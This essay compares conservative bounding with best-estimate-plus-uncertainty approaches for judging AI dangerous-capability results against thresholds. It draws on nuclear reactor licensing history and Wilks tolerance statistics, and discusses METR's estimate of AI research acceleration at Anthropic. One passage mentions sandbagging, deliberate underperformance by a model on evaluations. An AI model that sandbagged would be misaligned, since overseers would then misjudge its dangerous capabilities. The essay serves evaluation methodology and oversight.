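# Conservative Bounds and Best Estimates with Uncertainty in AI Capability Evaluation

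## What a capability evaluation is for, and two ways to handle its uncertainty

A capability evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what an AI model can do. Safety evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon or taking over the work of AI researchers. The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, the level at which its own policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards.

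No result of this kind is exact, and evaluators can allow for that in two ways. In conservative bounding, they make a pessimistic assumption at each uncertain step, so that the final figure should be at least as bad as reality. Alternatively, they can calculate as realistically as possible, estimate how wrong the answer might be, and compare the upper end of that range with the threshold. Nuclear engineers call this second method best estimate plus uncertainty, or BEPU, and their US regulator first allowed it in 1988. The two methods agree when a model is far below a threshold, but the choice between them can decide the outcome when it is close.

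Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automated research is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was close to this threshold. In its public report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less definite in a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

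METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its main benchmark analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval (a range built by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time) from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the wider case.

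In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model, reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. These conclusions may differ partly because of wording. The system card refers to a "sustained" acceleration attributable to AI, whereas the policy's test is whether the company observes or expects a doubling, and whether automated research is a plausible cause. The rest of the disagreement is about what can be concluded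 from a figure of 1.9 when the threshold is 2.

### Thresholds and the frameworks around them

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an association of AI developers, describes how companies usually get to such a figure. The least demanding check is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can stop there. Otherwise, evaluators test it for the skill that experts think is the bottleneck for a novice trying to make a weapon, such as competence at laboratory work. If no such bottleneck remains, they can simulate the threat by having novices attempt a mock version of the necessary steps, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much the model raises the success rate.

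A safety framework is the company policy that connects these tests to decisions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published one. Broadly, each company specifies a capability in advance, tests its models for it, and tightens the safeguards if a model has it. The names of the capability levels differ between companies. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests for "High" and "Critical" capabilities.

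Anthropic's research threshold is unusual because it includes a number. "Double the rate" means two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold advance in a year, the doubled rate would produce an eighty-one-fold advance. The baseline is also demanding, because the new pace must be double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest rate it sustained for at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

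Most thresholds are stated in words. A model crosses Anthropic's second biological and chemical threshold, CB-2, if it can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In June 2026 Anthropic placed its Mythos 5 model below that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold as well, again with some uncertainty. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the same verdict on the next model, then asked what higher score would have changed it.

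The safety margin is the distance between a calculated or measured value and the limit it must not cross. (Anthropic also uses the term "safety margin" in a different sense for its filters against misuse.) If the limit is a written statement about experts and the measurement is a test score, nobody can say how wide the margin is until someone translates one into the other.

### One score, two verdicts

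A hypothetical example shows how the two methods differ. An evaluator gives a model 100 tasks from a dangerous field, and experts have agreed that the threshold is solving 60% of such tasks. The model solves 40 tasks.

The score of 40 is uncertain for two reasons. First, a different hundred tasks would have given a different score, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Second, better prompting and tools would probably have raised the score, a shortfall that evaluators call the elicitation gap. Suppose the evaluator's realistic guess for this gap is 6 points, with a standard deviation of 5.

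For each source of uncertainty, the conservative evaluator takes a high value that the true one should exceed only one time in twenty, which is 8 points for the choice of tasks and 14 for elicitation. The BEPU evaluator adds the expected 6 points and then combines the two spreads. If they are independent and bell-shaped, the standard deviation of the total is about 7 points. The evaluator then adds another 11.5 points to reach the value that the total should exceed only one time in twenty.

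| Step | Conservative bounding | BEPU |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 40 | 40 |
| Better prompting and tools | +14 | +6 |
| Choice of tasks | +8 | 0 |
| Combined uncertainty | not calculated | +11.5 |
| Figure to compare with 60 | 62 | 57.5 |

The first evaluator treats the model as dangerous and the second does not, although both have the same evidence. The conservative sum is higher because it assumes that both pieces of bad luck occur together. But the BEPU verdict is sensitive to the spread on the elicitation guess, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. If that spread were 8 points instead of 5, the upper limit would be 61.4, over the line.

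Nuclear operators deal with the same divergence in their safety cases, the written arguments that a plant is safe enough. The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British industry, calls an analysis conservative if one would expect its models, data and assumptions to give a result on the safe side of the best estimate, and optimistic if it errs the other way. In the guide's example, the conservative estimate of a worker's dose in an accident is 60 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose), and the best estimate is 15. Only the conservative figure is above the 20 mSv threshold that the guide uses elsewhere to decide when an accident calls for a stricter kind of analysis.

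The guide also discusses results just below a threshold. Suppose an analyst calculates a dose of 19 mSv against the threshold of 20. If the calculation was demonstrably conservative, the forum advises leaving the figure alone, since "19 is always less than 20" and the real dose is more likely to be nearer 1.9 or even 0.19. METR's 1.9 against a threshold of 2 does not offer the same reassurance, because it is a central estimate and a good part of its range lies above the threshold. A reader who knows only that a result is "just below" a threshold can't tell whether conservative assumptions conceal a wide margin or the margin is about as thin as it looks. The forum recommends removing unquantified conservatism so that the analyst can show a larger, quantified margin.

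### The safe side, and how far to go along it

For dangerous capabilities, it is safer to overestimate the model, just as it is safer to assume a higher dose of radiation. This runs against ordinary scientific habit, because a careful researcher credits a system only with what it demonstrably did. In a safety evaluation, that restraint is optimistic in the guide's sense. If a model declines to answer 30 of 100 questions and the evaluator marks them as failures, the refusals lower the score whether or not the model knew the answers. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to check whether a low score reflects refusals or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model) before they interpret it as inability.

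A conservative estimate leans to the safe side, while a worst-case estimate implies that no credible case is worse. British regulators ask for conservative estimates of consequences in this kind of analysis, not worst-case ones. The guide describes an operator that routinely produced both worst-case and best-estimate doses, which differed by a factor of about 200 for radioactive material taken into the body. Reviewers found that the "best estimate" already contained many conservative assumptions. They considered it suitably conservative as it stood, which made the worst-case figure far higher than the analysis needed.

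A worst-case AI evaluation would have to assume an attacker with unlimited money and skill, and it is hard to see how any advanced model would pass. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold instead assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, because the company wants teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". This assumption is conservative, but it specifies the team's resources, so critics can dispute whether they are set at the right level.

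### What "best estimate" can mean

The realistic figure, or "best estimate", is also ambiguous. The Safety Directors Forum points out that the term might refer to the mean, the median (the middle value) or the mode (the most common value). The three are equal in a symmetrical distribution but can differ widely in a skewed one, and safety data are often skewed.

The guide gives activity figures for 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste. The mean was 0.3 gigabecquerels (GBq, a unit of radioactivity), one in ten consignments exceeded 2.0, one in a hundred exceeded 3.4, and the highest reached 29. For the mean to be 0.3, the lower nine tenths can have averaged only about 0.1. An analyst who took the typical consignment as the best estimate would get a figure well below the mean, and the maximum would be hundreds of times higher. The forum prefers the mean because it rises as the tail gets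 longer, while the mode, or most common value, can be badly optimistic.

The mean is less useful for measuring a capability. Suppose ten teams each spend a month trying to get the best performance out of one model on the invented test above. Eight reach 20%, one reaches 35% and one reaches 85%. The mode and median are 20% and the mean is 28%, all well below the 60% threshold. Yet the model can do the tasks, as one team showed.

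Waste consignments differ from each other, whereas the ten teams all had the same model, and nine of them had not found out what it could do. Risk analysts call the first situation aleatory uncertainty, which is variability in the thing itself and remains however much anyone studies it. They call the second epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that better evidence could reduce. The guide gives a good example of epistemic uncertainty, though it does not use the term. An old store holds waste drums with almost no records. A sample from one leaking drum contained uranium and no plutonium, but a monitor had given plutonium readings for every drum, possibly because uranium interferes with its measurements. Gram for gram, plutonium inside the body is about a million times more harmful than uranium. An average of the two possibilities would not describe any actual drum. For the leaking drum,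 the forum thinks it may well be reasonable to assume uranium. For the others, which nobody has sampled, it sees little choice but to assume plutonium.

METR's figures contain both sorts. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including models from all developers brought the estimate to 1.4. That might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Running the same tests again would not show which explanation is right. The alternatives mostly lower the bottom of the range, so they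 would not do much to reassure an evaluator who cares about the top end. Still, a range that left them out would overstate how precisely the figure is known.

Conservative bounding can handle ignorance of this kind without assigning it a probability, because the analyst simply assumes plutonium. BEPU needs a probability distribution, and an expert has to supply one where there are no data. Reactor analysts began with conservative assumptions and moved towards realistic calculation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI researchers are already adapting risk methods from nuclear power and aviation, and that emerging AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. If AI evaluation followed the same path as reactor analysis, people could see and dispute the margin, but someone would first have to say,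 with reasons, how far a model's true ability might lie above its score.

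## How reactor licensing moved from conservative assumptions to realistic models

Reactor analysts argued over this choice mainly in connection with loss-of-coolant accidents and the temperature that the tubes holding the fuel reach during them. Water cools the core of most power reactors. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. The thin zirconium-alloy tubes around the fuel, called cladding, react with steam as they get hotter, which makes them brittle and releases hydrogen and more heat. An emergency core cooling system is meant to flood the core with water before this reaction goes too far.

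Operators cannot break the largest pipe of a working plant to test its emergency cooling system, so they have to calculate the result. They must consider breaks of many sizes, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), sets the legal limits. The peak cladding temperature, which is the highest calculated temperature anywhere on the cladding, must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Oxidation may consume no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness, and the core must keep a shape that water can still cool. Regulators chose the temperature and oxidation limits as proxies for that coolable shape.

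### The 1974 rule

According to *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US*, US regulators at first relied on their experience with small reactors, which they could not apply to the larger ones that followed. After public hearings in 1973, they issued a rule, in force from January 1974, with an annex called Appendix K that prescribed how to do the calculation. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later counted about 40 required and acceptable features in Appendix K.

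Some of these features are pessimistic by a stated amount. The eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50—ECCS Evaluation Models* requires the analyst to assume that the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for instrument error. The analyst must also set the heat from decaying fission products at 1.2 times the value in a 1971 draft standard, which already assumes that the reactor has been running forever. Other features are pessimistic assumptions about the physics. In some accidents, escaping steam can sweep emergency water out through the break before it reaches the core. For breaks in the pipes that return cooled water to a pressurized-water reactor, the analyst must subtract all the emergency water injected during this period. Once a spot on the cladding has become too hot for normal boiling, the analyst may not assume that normal boiling resumes there during the first phase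 of the accident, even if the calculated conditions would justify it.

The basis for these numbers was not always clear. When the NRC reconsidered the 2% power margin about 25 years later, it found no explicit basis for it in the 1974 record. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, quotes that admission in its *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*. Since 2000, operators have been allowed to assume a smaller margin if they show that it covers the error in their power measurements.

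### How large the conservatism was

Three years after the rule came into force, Kessler and Fader (1977) published two calculations for the same plant, the System 80 reactor made by Combustion Engineering. They adjusted the peak power in the fuel until the Appendix K method gave a cladding temperature of about 2,200 °F, the limit. Then they repeated the calculation at the same peak power with what they called a best-judgment model. The maximum temperature was 980 °F (544 °C) lower, at roughly 1,220 °F. At such temperatures the cladding would neither oxidize nor burst.

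That difference is larger than the one between Appendix K and BEPU as regulators later defined it. Kessler and Fader removed the 20% addition to decay heat, but they also dropped the worst type of pipe break and assumed that all the active safety equipment worked normally. They gave no confidence level for the result. They compared a licensing calculation with what engineers expected to happen, and a regulator would not have accepted all of the difference as usable margin.

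*Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes an early study that started from a full Appendix K calculation and removed five conservative assumptions one after another, recalculating the accident each time. Two of the five were the rules for decay heat and for emergency water lost through the break. Together, the five assumptions had added about 700 °F (390 °C) of margin to the peak temperature during reflood, when emergency water rises through the core, but very little to the earlier peak during blowdown, when the original water rushes out.

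Experiments in the late 1970s and early 1980s provided the data for better models and confirmed that Appendix K was highly conservative overall. Most of the test rigs were much smaller than a reactor, so it was uncertain how well their results applied at full scale. A critic of the NRC's plans objected that full-scale data on the loss of emergency water were not yet available. The NRC replied in the Federal Register (1988), the government's journal of new rules, that the remaining full-scale tests would only confirm the smaller ones and reduce the uncertainty. One full-scale test had already shown more margin than tests in the small rigs had.

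### Conservative rules that misled

The same research found an error in the opposite direction. Appendix K had listed a formula by Dougall and Rohsenow as acceptable for calculating how fast heat passes from the cladding to the steam and water around it. Under certain conditions the formula overestimates this cooling, so the calculated cladding temperature is too low. Several operators were using it in approved calculations.

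The NRC removed the formula from the list but let these operators keep using it, because their calculations were still very conservative overall. However, an operator that changed its model in a way that lowered the calculated peak by 50 °F or more could no longer use the formula where it gave optimistic results. This compromise was sensible, but it depended on the NRC knowing the size of the overall margin. The NRC had learned this by running realistic programs alongside the conservative ones, and could not have determined from Appendix K alone whether the optimistic formula mattered.

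Glaeser (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*, warns that conservative models do not always give conservative results, and may show a misleading sequence of accident events on an unrealistic timescale. This matters to anyone who uses the calculation to decide what equipment to install or what operators should do. The NRC also complained that Appendix K diverted its staff and the industry from matters relevant to safety to analyses based on assumptions "known to be nonphysical".

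### The 1988 amendment

The NRC first loosened the rule in 1983, within existing law. An interim policy, described in NRC's *Item C-4*, let companies use statistical uncertainty analysis to justify relaxing any conservative assumption that Appendix K did not strictly require. The NRC approved a realistic method from General Electric on this basis in 1985.

The amendment of September 1988 went further by allowing an operator to replace the prescribed assumptions with a model that "realistically describes the behavior of the reactor system". The operator had to compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty, and show a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC considered the probability high enough if the 95th percentile of the calculated distribution was within the limits. The amendment did not change the 2,200 °F limit.

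In public comments on the proposal, one critic called the change illegal because its only purpose was to save money and there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC answered that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and that it was right to reduce them as the uncertainty shrank. It said Appendix K had served the public well in 1974, when little was known, but that money spent on maintaining an unnecessary margin could do more for safety elsewhere. The NRC also argued that a large pipe break was so improbable that the choice of method would have little effect on public risk. This last argument depends on the accident being improbable, so it would not apply to a hazard whose probability was high or unknown.

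Commissioner Asselstine had asked whether the new rule should include explicit extra conservatism. The NRC decided against it, reasoning that the uncertainty analysis already provided some conservatism and that more would defeat the purpose of a realistic calculation. It was less confident in the uncertainty analysis itself, which it called "new and untried" apart from General Electric's work. Two review groups were generally favorable, but some reviewers doubted that anyone could demonstrate the method for a whole accident.

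The amendment also relaxed the requirements for reporting errors. Until then, NRC staff had expected a report and a new analysis whenever a change to the model moved the peak temperature by more than 20 °F. The new rule requires operators to report errors in their models within 30 days if the errors change the peak by more than 50 °F in total, and at least once a year otherwise. The total ignores the direction of each error, so one that raises the result by 40 °F and another that lowers it by 40 °F add up to 80 °F. The NRC reasoned that a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model.

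### What a realistic calculation has to do

The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (Regulatory Guide 1.157, May 1989) explained what the regulator would accept. The guide uses "best estimate" to mean "realistic", not in a statistical sense, so it avoids the choice between mean, median and mode. Under the guide, each model within the calculation should nevertheless predict the mean of the relevant experimental data, whereas a conservative model would bound the data. Analysts who leave out a physical effect should normally widen the uncertainty to allow for it rather than shift the answer towards the safe side. If they apply a formula outside the range of the experiments behind it, they must account for that as well.

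The guide still allows analysts to keep a conservative assumption if it hardly affects the result, if they can find only an upper bound for the quantity, or if the application doesn't need full realism. They may not use so many such assumptions that the result becomes unrealistic. They should choose the worst starting conditions expected over the plant's life, but they need not combine conditions that can't occur together, such as the uneven power of new fuel and the decay heat of old fuel.

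To show that such an analysis was feasible, the NRC and its contractors developed a procedure called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty, or CSAU ("code" here means a computer program). It has 14 steps. The first six establish whether the program is fit for the job:

1. Specify the accident.
2. Choose the plant.
3. Identify the physical processes involved and rank them by importance.
4. Freeze one version of the program, so that later changes cannot affect the conclusions.
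5. Collect its documentation.
6. Compare what the program can calculate with what the accident requires.

The ranking in step 3 makes the rest feasible. Dozens of processes go on at once in an accident, and nobody has the resources to quantify the uncertainty in all of them. Experts therefore judge how strongly each one affects the cladding temperature, which is the quantity the safety limit applies to here, and record the results in a phenomena identification and ranking table. In the demonstration by Boyack and colleagues, for a large break in a Westinghouse reactor, six groups of processes ranked highest. They included the flow through the break, the heat stored in the fuel, and "steam binding", in which steam holds back the rising water. The weakness of this method is that a process the experts wrongly rank low may never enter the uncertainty calculation, and the final range will look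 just as precise without it.

In steps 7 to 10, the analysts measure the program's accuracy. They select experiments, divide the plant into cells for the calculation, compare the program's predictions with the measurements, and check whether the errors change with the size of the apparatus. For this last check, the team had tests at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths, one-fifth and full scale. They found that the program overestimated how much emergency water reached the bottom of the vessel in the small rigs but underestimated it at full size.

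In steps 11 to 14, the analysts add the uncertainty about the state of the plant, vary the important inputs, combine the effects, and state the total uncertainty. Each run of the program was slow, so the team fitted a simple formula to 184 calculated temperatures and used it to estimate the temperature for 50,000 random combinations of inputs. They gave every value within an input's range the same probability because the literature did not support any particular distribution.

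The mean for the accident's last temperature peak was 758 °F, and the 95% level was 578 °F higher. The team then added 236 °F for five effects that it had estimated separately with bounding calculations, mostly because the program modeled them badly or not at all. The largest of these additions, 160 °F, corrected for an optimistic heat-transfer formula in the program. The final figure was 1,572 °F (856 °C), 628 °F below the limit.

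So even the model case of BEPU used a good deal of conservative bounding where the team had no better way to deal with a defect. The result also shows why a best estimate alone is not enough, since an analyst who looked only at the averages would have wrongly picked blowdown as the limiting moment. On average the cladding was hottest then, with a mean of 1,272 °F after the corrections, against 994 °F at the last peak. But the uncertainty grew as the accident went on, and at the 95% level the last peak was slightly higher.

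### Four ways to combine the assumptions

Not all other countries followed the American rule. In 2009 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a safety guide that sorts the approaches into four types. Glaeser describes the first three, which were in use for licensing at the time. The fourth also replaces fixed assumptions about whether equipment works with the probability that it does.

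| IAEA option | Computer program | Which safety equipment works | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conservative | Conservative | Conservative assumption | Conservative |
| 2. Combined | Realistic | Conservative assumption | Conservative |
| 3. Best estimate plus uncertainty | Realistic, with uncertainty | Conservative assumption | Realistic with uncertainty, or conservative |
| 4. Risk-informed | Realistic, with uncertainty | Based on failure probabilities | Realistic, with uncertainty |

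In the usual form of BEPU, analysts describe the physics realistically but do not assume that all the pumps start. Under Regulatory Guide 1.157, they should consider a single failure in the safety system and analyze the accident both with only the plant's own power supply and with only power from outside. A BEPU result therefore realistically describes an accident in which part of the protection has failed. This is also why an operator could not have claimed the whole 980 °F that Kessler and Fader found.

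Many countries settled on option 2, which combines a realistic program with pessimistic inputs and does not require quantifying the uncertainty. Glaeser tested this approach on a large German reactor. He set the reactor power, the decay heat, two properties of the fuel and the temperature of the emergency water to conservative values, and compared the result with the upper limit from a full uncertainty analysis. The conservative calculation covered the highest temperature in the accident. At other times it fell below the upper limit, and so would have overstated the safety margin, because pessimistic inputs did not make up for errors in the program's own models.

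BEPU has its own difficulty, because analysts must choose the range of each uncertain input. In international exercises, teams that analyzed the same event got different answers, even in their basic calculations, before adding any uncertainty. Glaeser concludes that the choice of ranges affects the result much more than the statistical details specialists were debating. By 2010, seven countries were using BEPU in licensing, including the United States, Brazil, South Korea and Spain.

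### What operators gained, and what they may still do

The 1974 rule cost operators money because a plant whose calculated temperature was close to 2,200 °F had to limit the power in its fuel. A realistic calculation removed that restriction without any change to the plant. The NRC expected some operators to save several million dollars a year in fuel and running costs. Others could apply for a power uprate, permission to run the reactor at a higher output. The NRC thought other hardware would limit the increase to about 5%, which it valued at $18 million to $127 million per plant in replacement electricity over time.

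Asselstine had also asked whether to forbid such increases until the NRC had resolved its outstanding questions about severe accidents. The NRC decided not to. It calculated that raising power by 5% would add less than 5% to the radioactive material that could escape in a meltdown, which was negligible compared with the uncertainty about how much would escape. It acknowledged that plants running at higher power would have less margin below the temperature limit, and that some operators might reduce their emergency cooling equipment. But freedom to rearrange the fuel could protect the reactor vessel from radiation damage. The NRC concluded that the net effect on safety would vary from plant to plant.

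Glaeser reports that many operators applied for uprates once the new calculations showed how much margin they had. The uprates used up part of that margin and brought operators closer to the limits again. A mistake in the uncertainty analysis now mattered more, and regulators began to look harder at how operators had done the calculations.

Current US regulations let operators use either Appendix K or the realistic method. In 1988 the NRC decided to accept Appendix K indefinitely, as 17 of the 21 commenters on the point had recommended. It thought that both methods protected the public adequately and that a plant with nothing to gain from a new analysis should not have to pay for one. When the NRC revised the power margin in 2000, it noted that most evaluations still followed Appendix K.

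In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed a voluntary alternative that sets a "transition break size". For pipe breaks larger than this, which are very rare, operators could use best-estimate analysis and also make realistic assumptions about the plant's backup equipment, where ordinary BEPU keeps conservative ones. Operators would have to show that any resulting increase in risk was very small. The idea goes back at least to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), a proposal that the agency later dropped.

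According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the wider package would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and hoped to have a final version before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late October the agency completed a separate rule on the use of government test data. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes it as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations finalized under the presidential order that prompted both.

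## What a 95/95 result asserts and what it leaves out

In its 1989 guide, the NRC asked operators to show a 95% probability of staying within the safety limits. It said little about the further uncertainty that arose because the programs were slow, so analysts could run them only a limited number of times and knew the spread of the results only roughly. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book published by Spain's nuclear regulator, traces the change to the German company GRS, which began to run the full program with randomly chosen inputs, instead of a simple formula fitted to it, and to apply a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks had proved in 1941. Most other BEPU analysts followed, and regulators began to require two percentages instead of one. The usual requirement, the 95/95 criterion, is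 to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes lie within the limit.

The 95% of outcomes is called the coverage. If 95% of the results the program could give are below 2,000 °F, then 2,000 °F has 95% coverage. The results vary because nobody knows the inputs exactly, and different plausible inputs give different temperatures.

The confidence level accounts for chance variation between samples. An analyst with a few dozen results cannot tell exactly which temperature has 95% coverage, so they choose one by a procedure that would give at least 95% coverage in at least 95% of repeated samples. Statisticians call the chosen value a one-sided upper tolerance limit. The analyst then checks that it is below the safety limit, such as 2,200 °F for the cladding. With a million runs, the analyst would know the 95th percentile almost exactly, but one result in twenty would still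 lie above it.

### Why 59 runs are enough

Wilks's simplest tolerance limit is the largest result in the sample. Let Q be the true 95th percentile of the program's results. The limit is too low only if every run falls below Q. Each random run has a 0.95 probability of doing so, so the probability for all n independent runs is 0.95^n. The confidence that the limit is at least Q is therefore 1 − 0.95^n, which is 0.949 for 58 runs and 0.9515 for 59.

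This proof works for any continuous distribution and any number of uncertain inputs. (It does not depend on anything about reactors either, so it also holds for randomly drawn AI tests.)

The largest of 59 results is an erratic quantity, because a single extreme run determines it. Analysts who can afford more runs can use the second largest result instead. It is too low if at most one run exceeds Q, so the confidence is 1 − 0.95^n − n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1), which first reaches 95% at 93 runs. The third largest result needs 124. Mendizábal Sanz compares the three:

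| Runs | Result used as tolerance limit | Average coverage | Chance that it exceeds the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 98.3% | 45% |
| 93 | Second largest | 97.9% | 24% |
| 124 | Third largest | 97.6% | 13% |

All three meet the 95/95 criterion, but the smaller samples tend to give a higher limit than necessary. If 1% of a plant's possible results exceed the safety limit, well within the permitted 5%, the 59-run test would still reject the plant 45% of the time, and the 124-run test would reject it 13% of the time. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) describes the same trade-off between the number of runs and the steadiness of the estimate.

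*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls the overshoot a major limitation of Wilks's method and attributes it to discreteness, since the analyst has to pick one of the sampled results as the bound. With 76 runs, for instance, the second largest result gives only 90% confidence, so the analyst must use the largest, which gives 98%. Mendizábal Sanz points out that a regulator may welcome the excess because it adds to the safety margin.

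### An example with invented temperatures

Suppose an operator commits to 59 runs and the three highest temperatures are 2,085, 2,030 and 2,010 °F. The tolerance limit is the highest of these, 2,085 °F. The plant passes because this is 115 °F below the safety limit of 2,200 °F. The operator can claim 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible results are below 2,085 °F. This does not rule out results above 2,200 °F, because up to one in twenty could be anywhere above the tolerance limit.

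Now suppose the operator had committed to 93 runs, and the two highest results were 2,230 and 2,140 °F. The second-highest result is the one compared with the safety limit, so the plant passes again even though one run exceeded that limit.

The operator must choose the number of runs beforehand and accept the outcome. If slightly more than 5% of the possible results exceed the safety limit, the plant should fail, but it will still pass a 59-run test almost 5% of the time by luck. An operator who quietly draws a new sample after each failure has nearly a 10% chance of passing within two attempts and a 22% chance within five.

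A plant must also meet several limits at once, and passing a separate 95/95 test for each does not establish 95/95 for all of them together. Mendizábal Sanz's simple solution is to divide each of a run's results by its limit and keep the largest ratio. A run with a peak temperature of 2,090 °F and 15% oxidation, against limits of 2,200 °F and 17%, has ratios of 0.95 and 0.88, so it scores 0.95. If the largest score in 59 runs is below 1, the plant meets the 95/95 criterion for both limits jointly.

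### The objection that a second analysis may disagree

Pál and Makai, who published on these methods with Guba in 2003, think a safety analysis should give roughly the same answer when repeated. Wilks's method doesn't guarantee this. If two analysts each run the same program 59 times for the same plant, the second is as likely to get a higher maximum as a lower one.

In *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2013) showed how much the maximum can vary between samples by replacing the reactor program with random numbers from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was about 27.7. The largest of their first 59 numbers was about 45. They then drew 1,000 more samples of 59, whose maxima ranged from 22 to 132, and 234 of those maxima exceeded the first sample's. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) had drawn four samples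 of 100 from the same distribution, with maxima of about 33, 38, 36 and 53. If the safety limit were 40, analysts using the first three samples would have called the system safe, and an analyst using the fourth would not.

About 940 of the 1,000 maxima were above the true 95th percentile, as expected at 95% confidence. In the example with a limit of 40, more than 99% of the distribution lies below the limit, so the three passes were correct and the failure was a false alarm. The scatter is therefore mainly a problem for the operator, as long as nobody can select a favorable sample.

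Pál and Makai propose a sign test instead, which counts how many results are below the safety limit and ignores how far each is from it. They would accept a system if 99 of 100 runs pass, or 195 of 200. The test extends easily to several limits, since a run passes only if it meets all of them.

However, the sign test is nearly the same as Wilks's method. Mendizábal and Pelayo (2008), in *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the "Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty" Methodologies*, explain that if the second largest of 105 results is below the safety limit, then at least 104 of the 105 runs have passed. The Clopper-Pearson limit, a standard exact formula for estimating a pass rate, then gives 97% confidence that at least 95% of the possible results are below the safety limit, as Wilks's method does. Pál and Makai themselves describe the sign test as a variant of Clopper-Pearson. The number of passes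 also changes from one sample to the next, so adopting the sign test would not make the analysis repeatable.

Their published acceptance table is also slightly too lenient because they used an approximation. It accepts 108 passes in 110 runs, which gives only about 92% confidence when calculated exactly. Allowing two failures at 95% confidence requires 124 runs, as in Wilks's method.

More runs reduce the scatter, and regulators can prevent operators from exploiting what remains. Computers generate "random" inputs from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sample. Mendizábal Sanz suggests that the regulator either impose the seed or verify that an automatic process outside the analyst's control chose it.

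### What the percentages do not cover

Wilks's theorem is about the results the program would give. Whether those results describe a reactor depends on the inputs and the program.

Experts have usually chosen the input distributions from the literature and their own judgment, a method Mendizábal Sanz considers open to subjectivity. If they make the distributions too narrow, the tolerance limit will be too low. Suppose real and calculated outcomes both follow bell curves with the same mean, but the standard deviation of the real outcomes is 1.5 times as large. The 95th percentile of the calculated outcomes would then cover only 86% of real outcomes, and running the program more times would not reveal the error.

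When experts know only the range of an input, they often treat every value in the range as equally probable, as the NRC's demonstration team did. Mendizábal Sanz notes that this is a much stronger assumption than the range alone. Analysts also hold some quantities fixed. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, call these "latent data" and leave the choice to engineering judgment. The final percentages don't account for any uncertainty about these quantities or for any physical process that the program leaves out.

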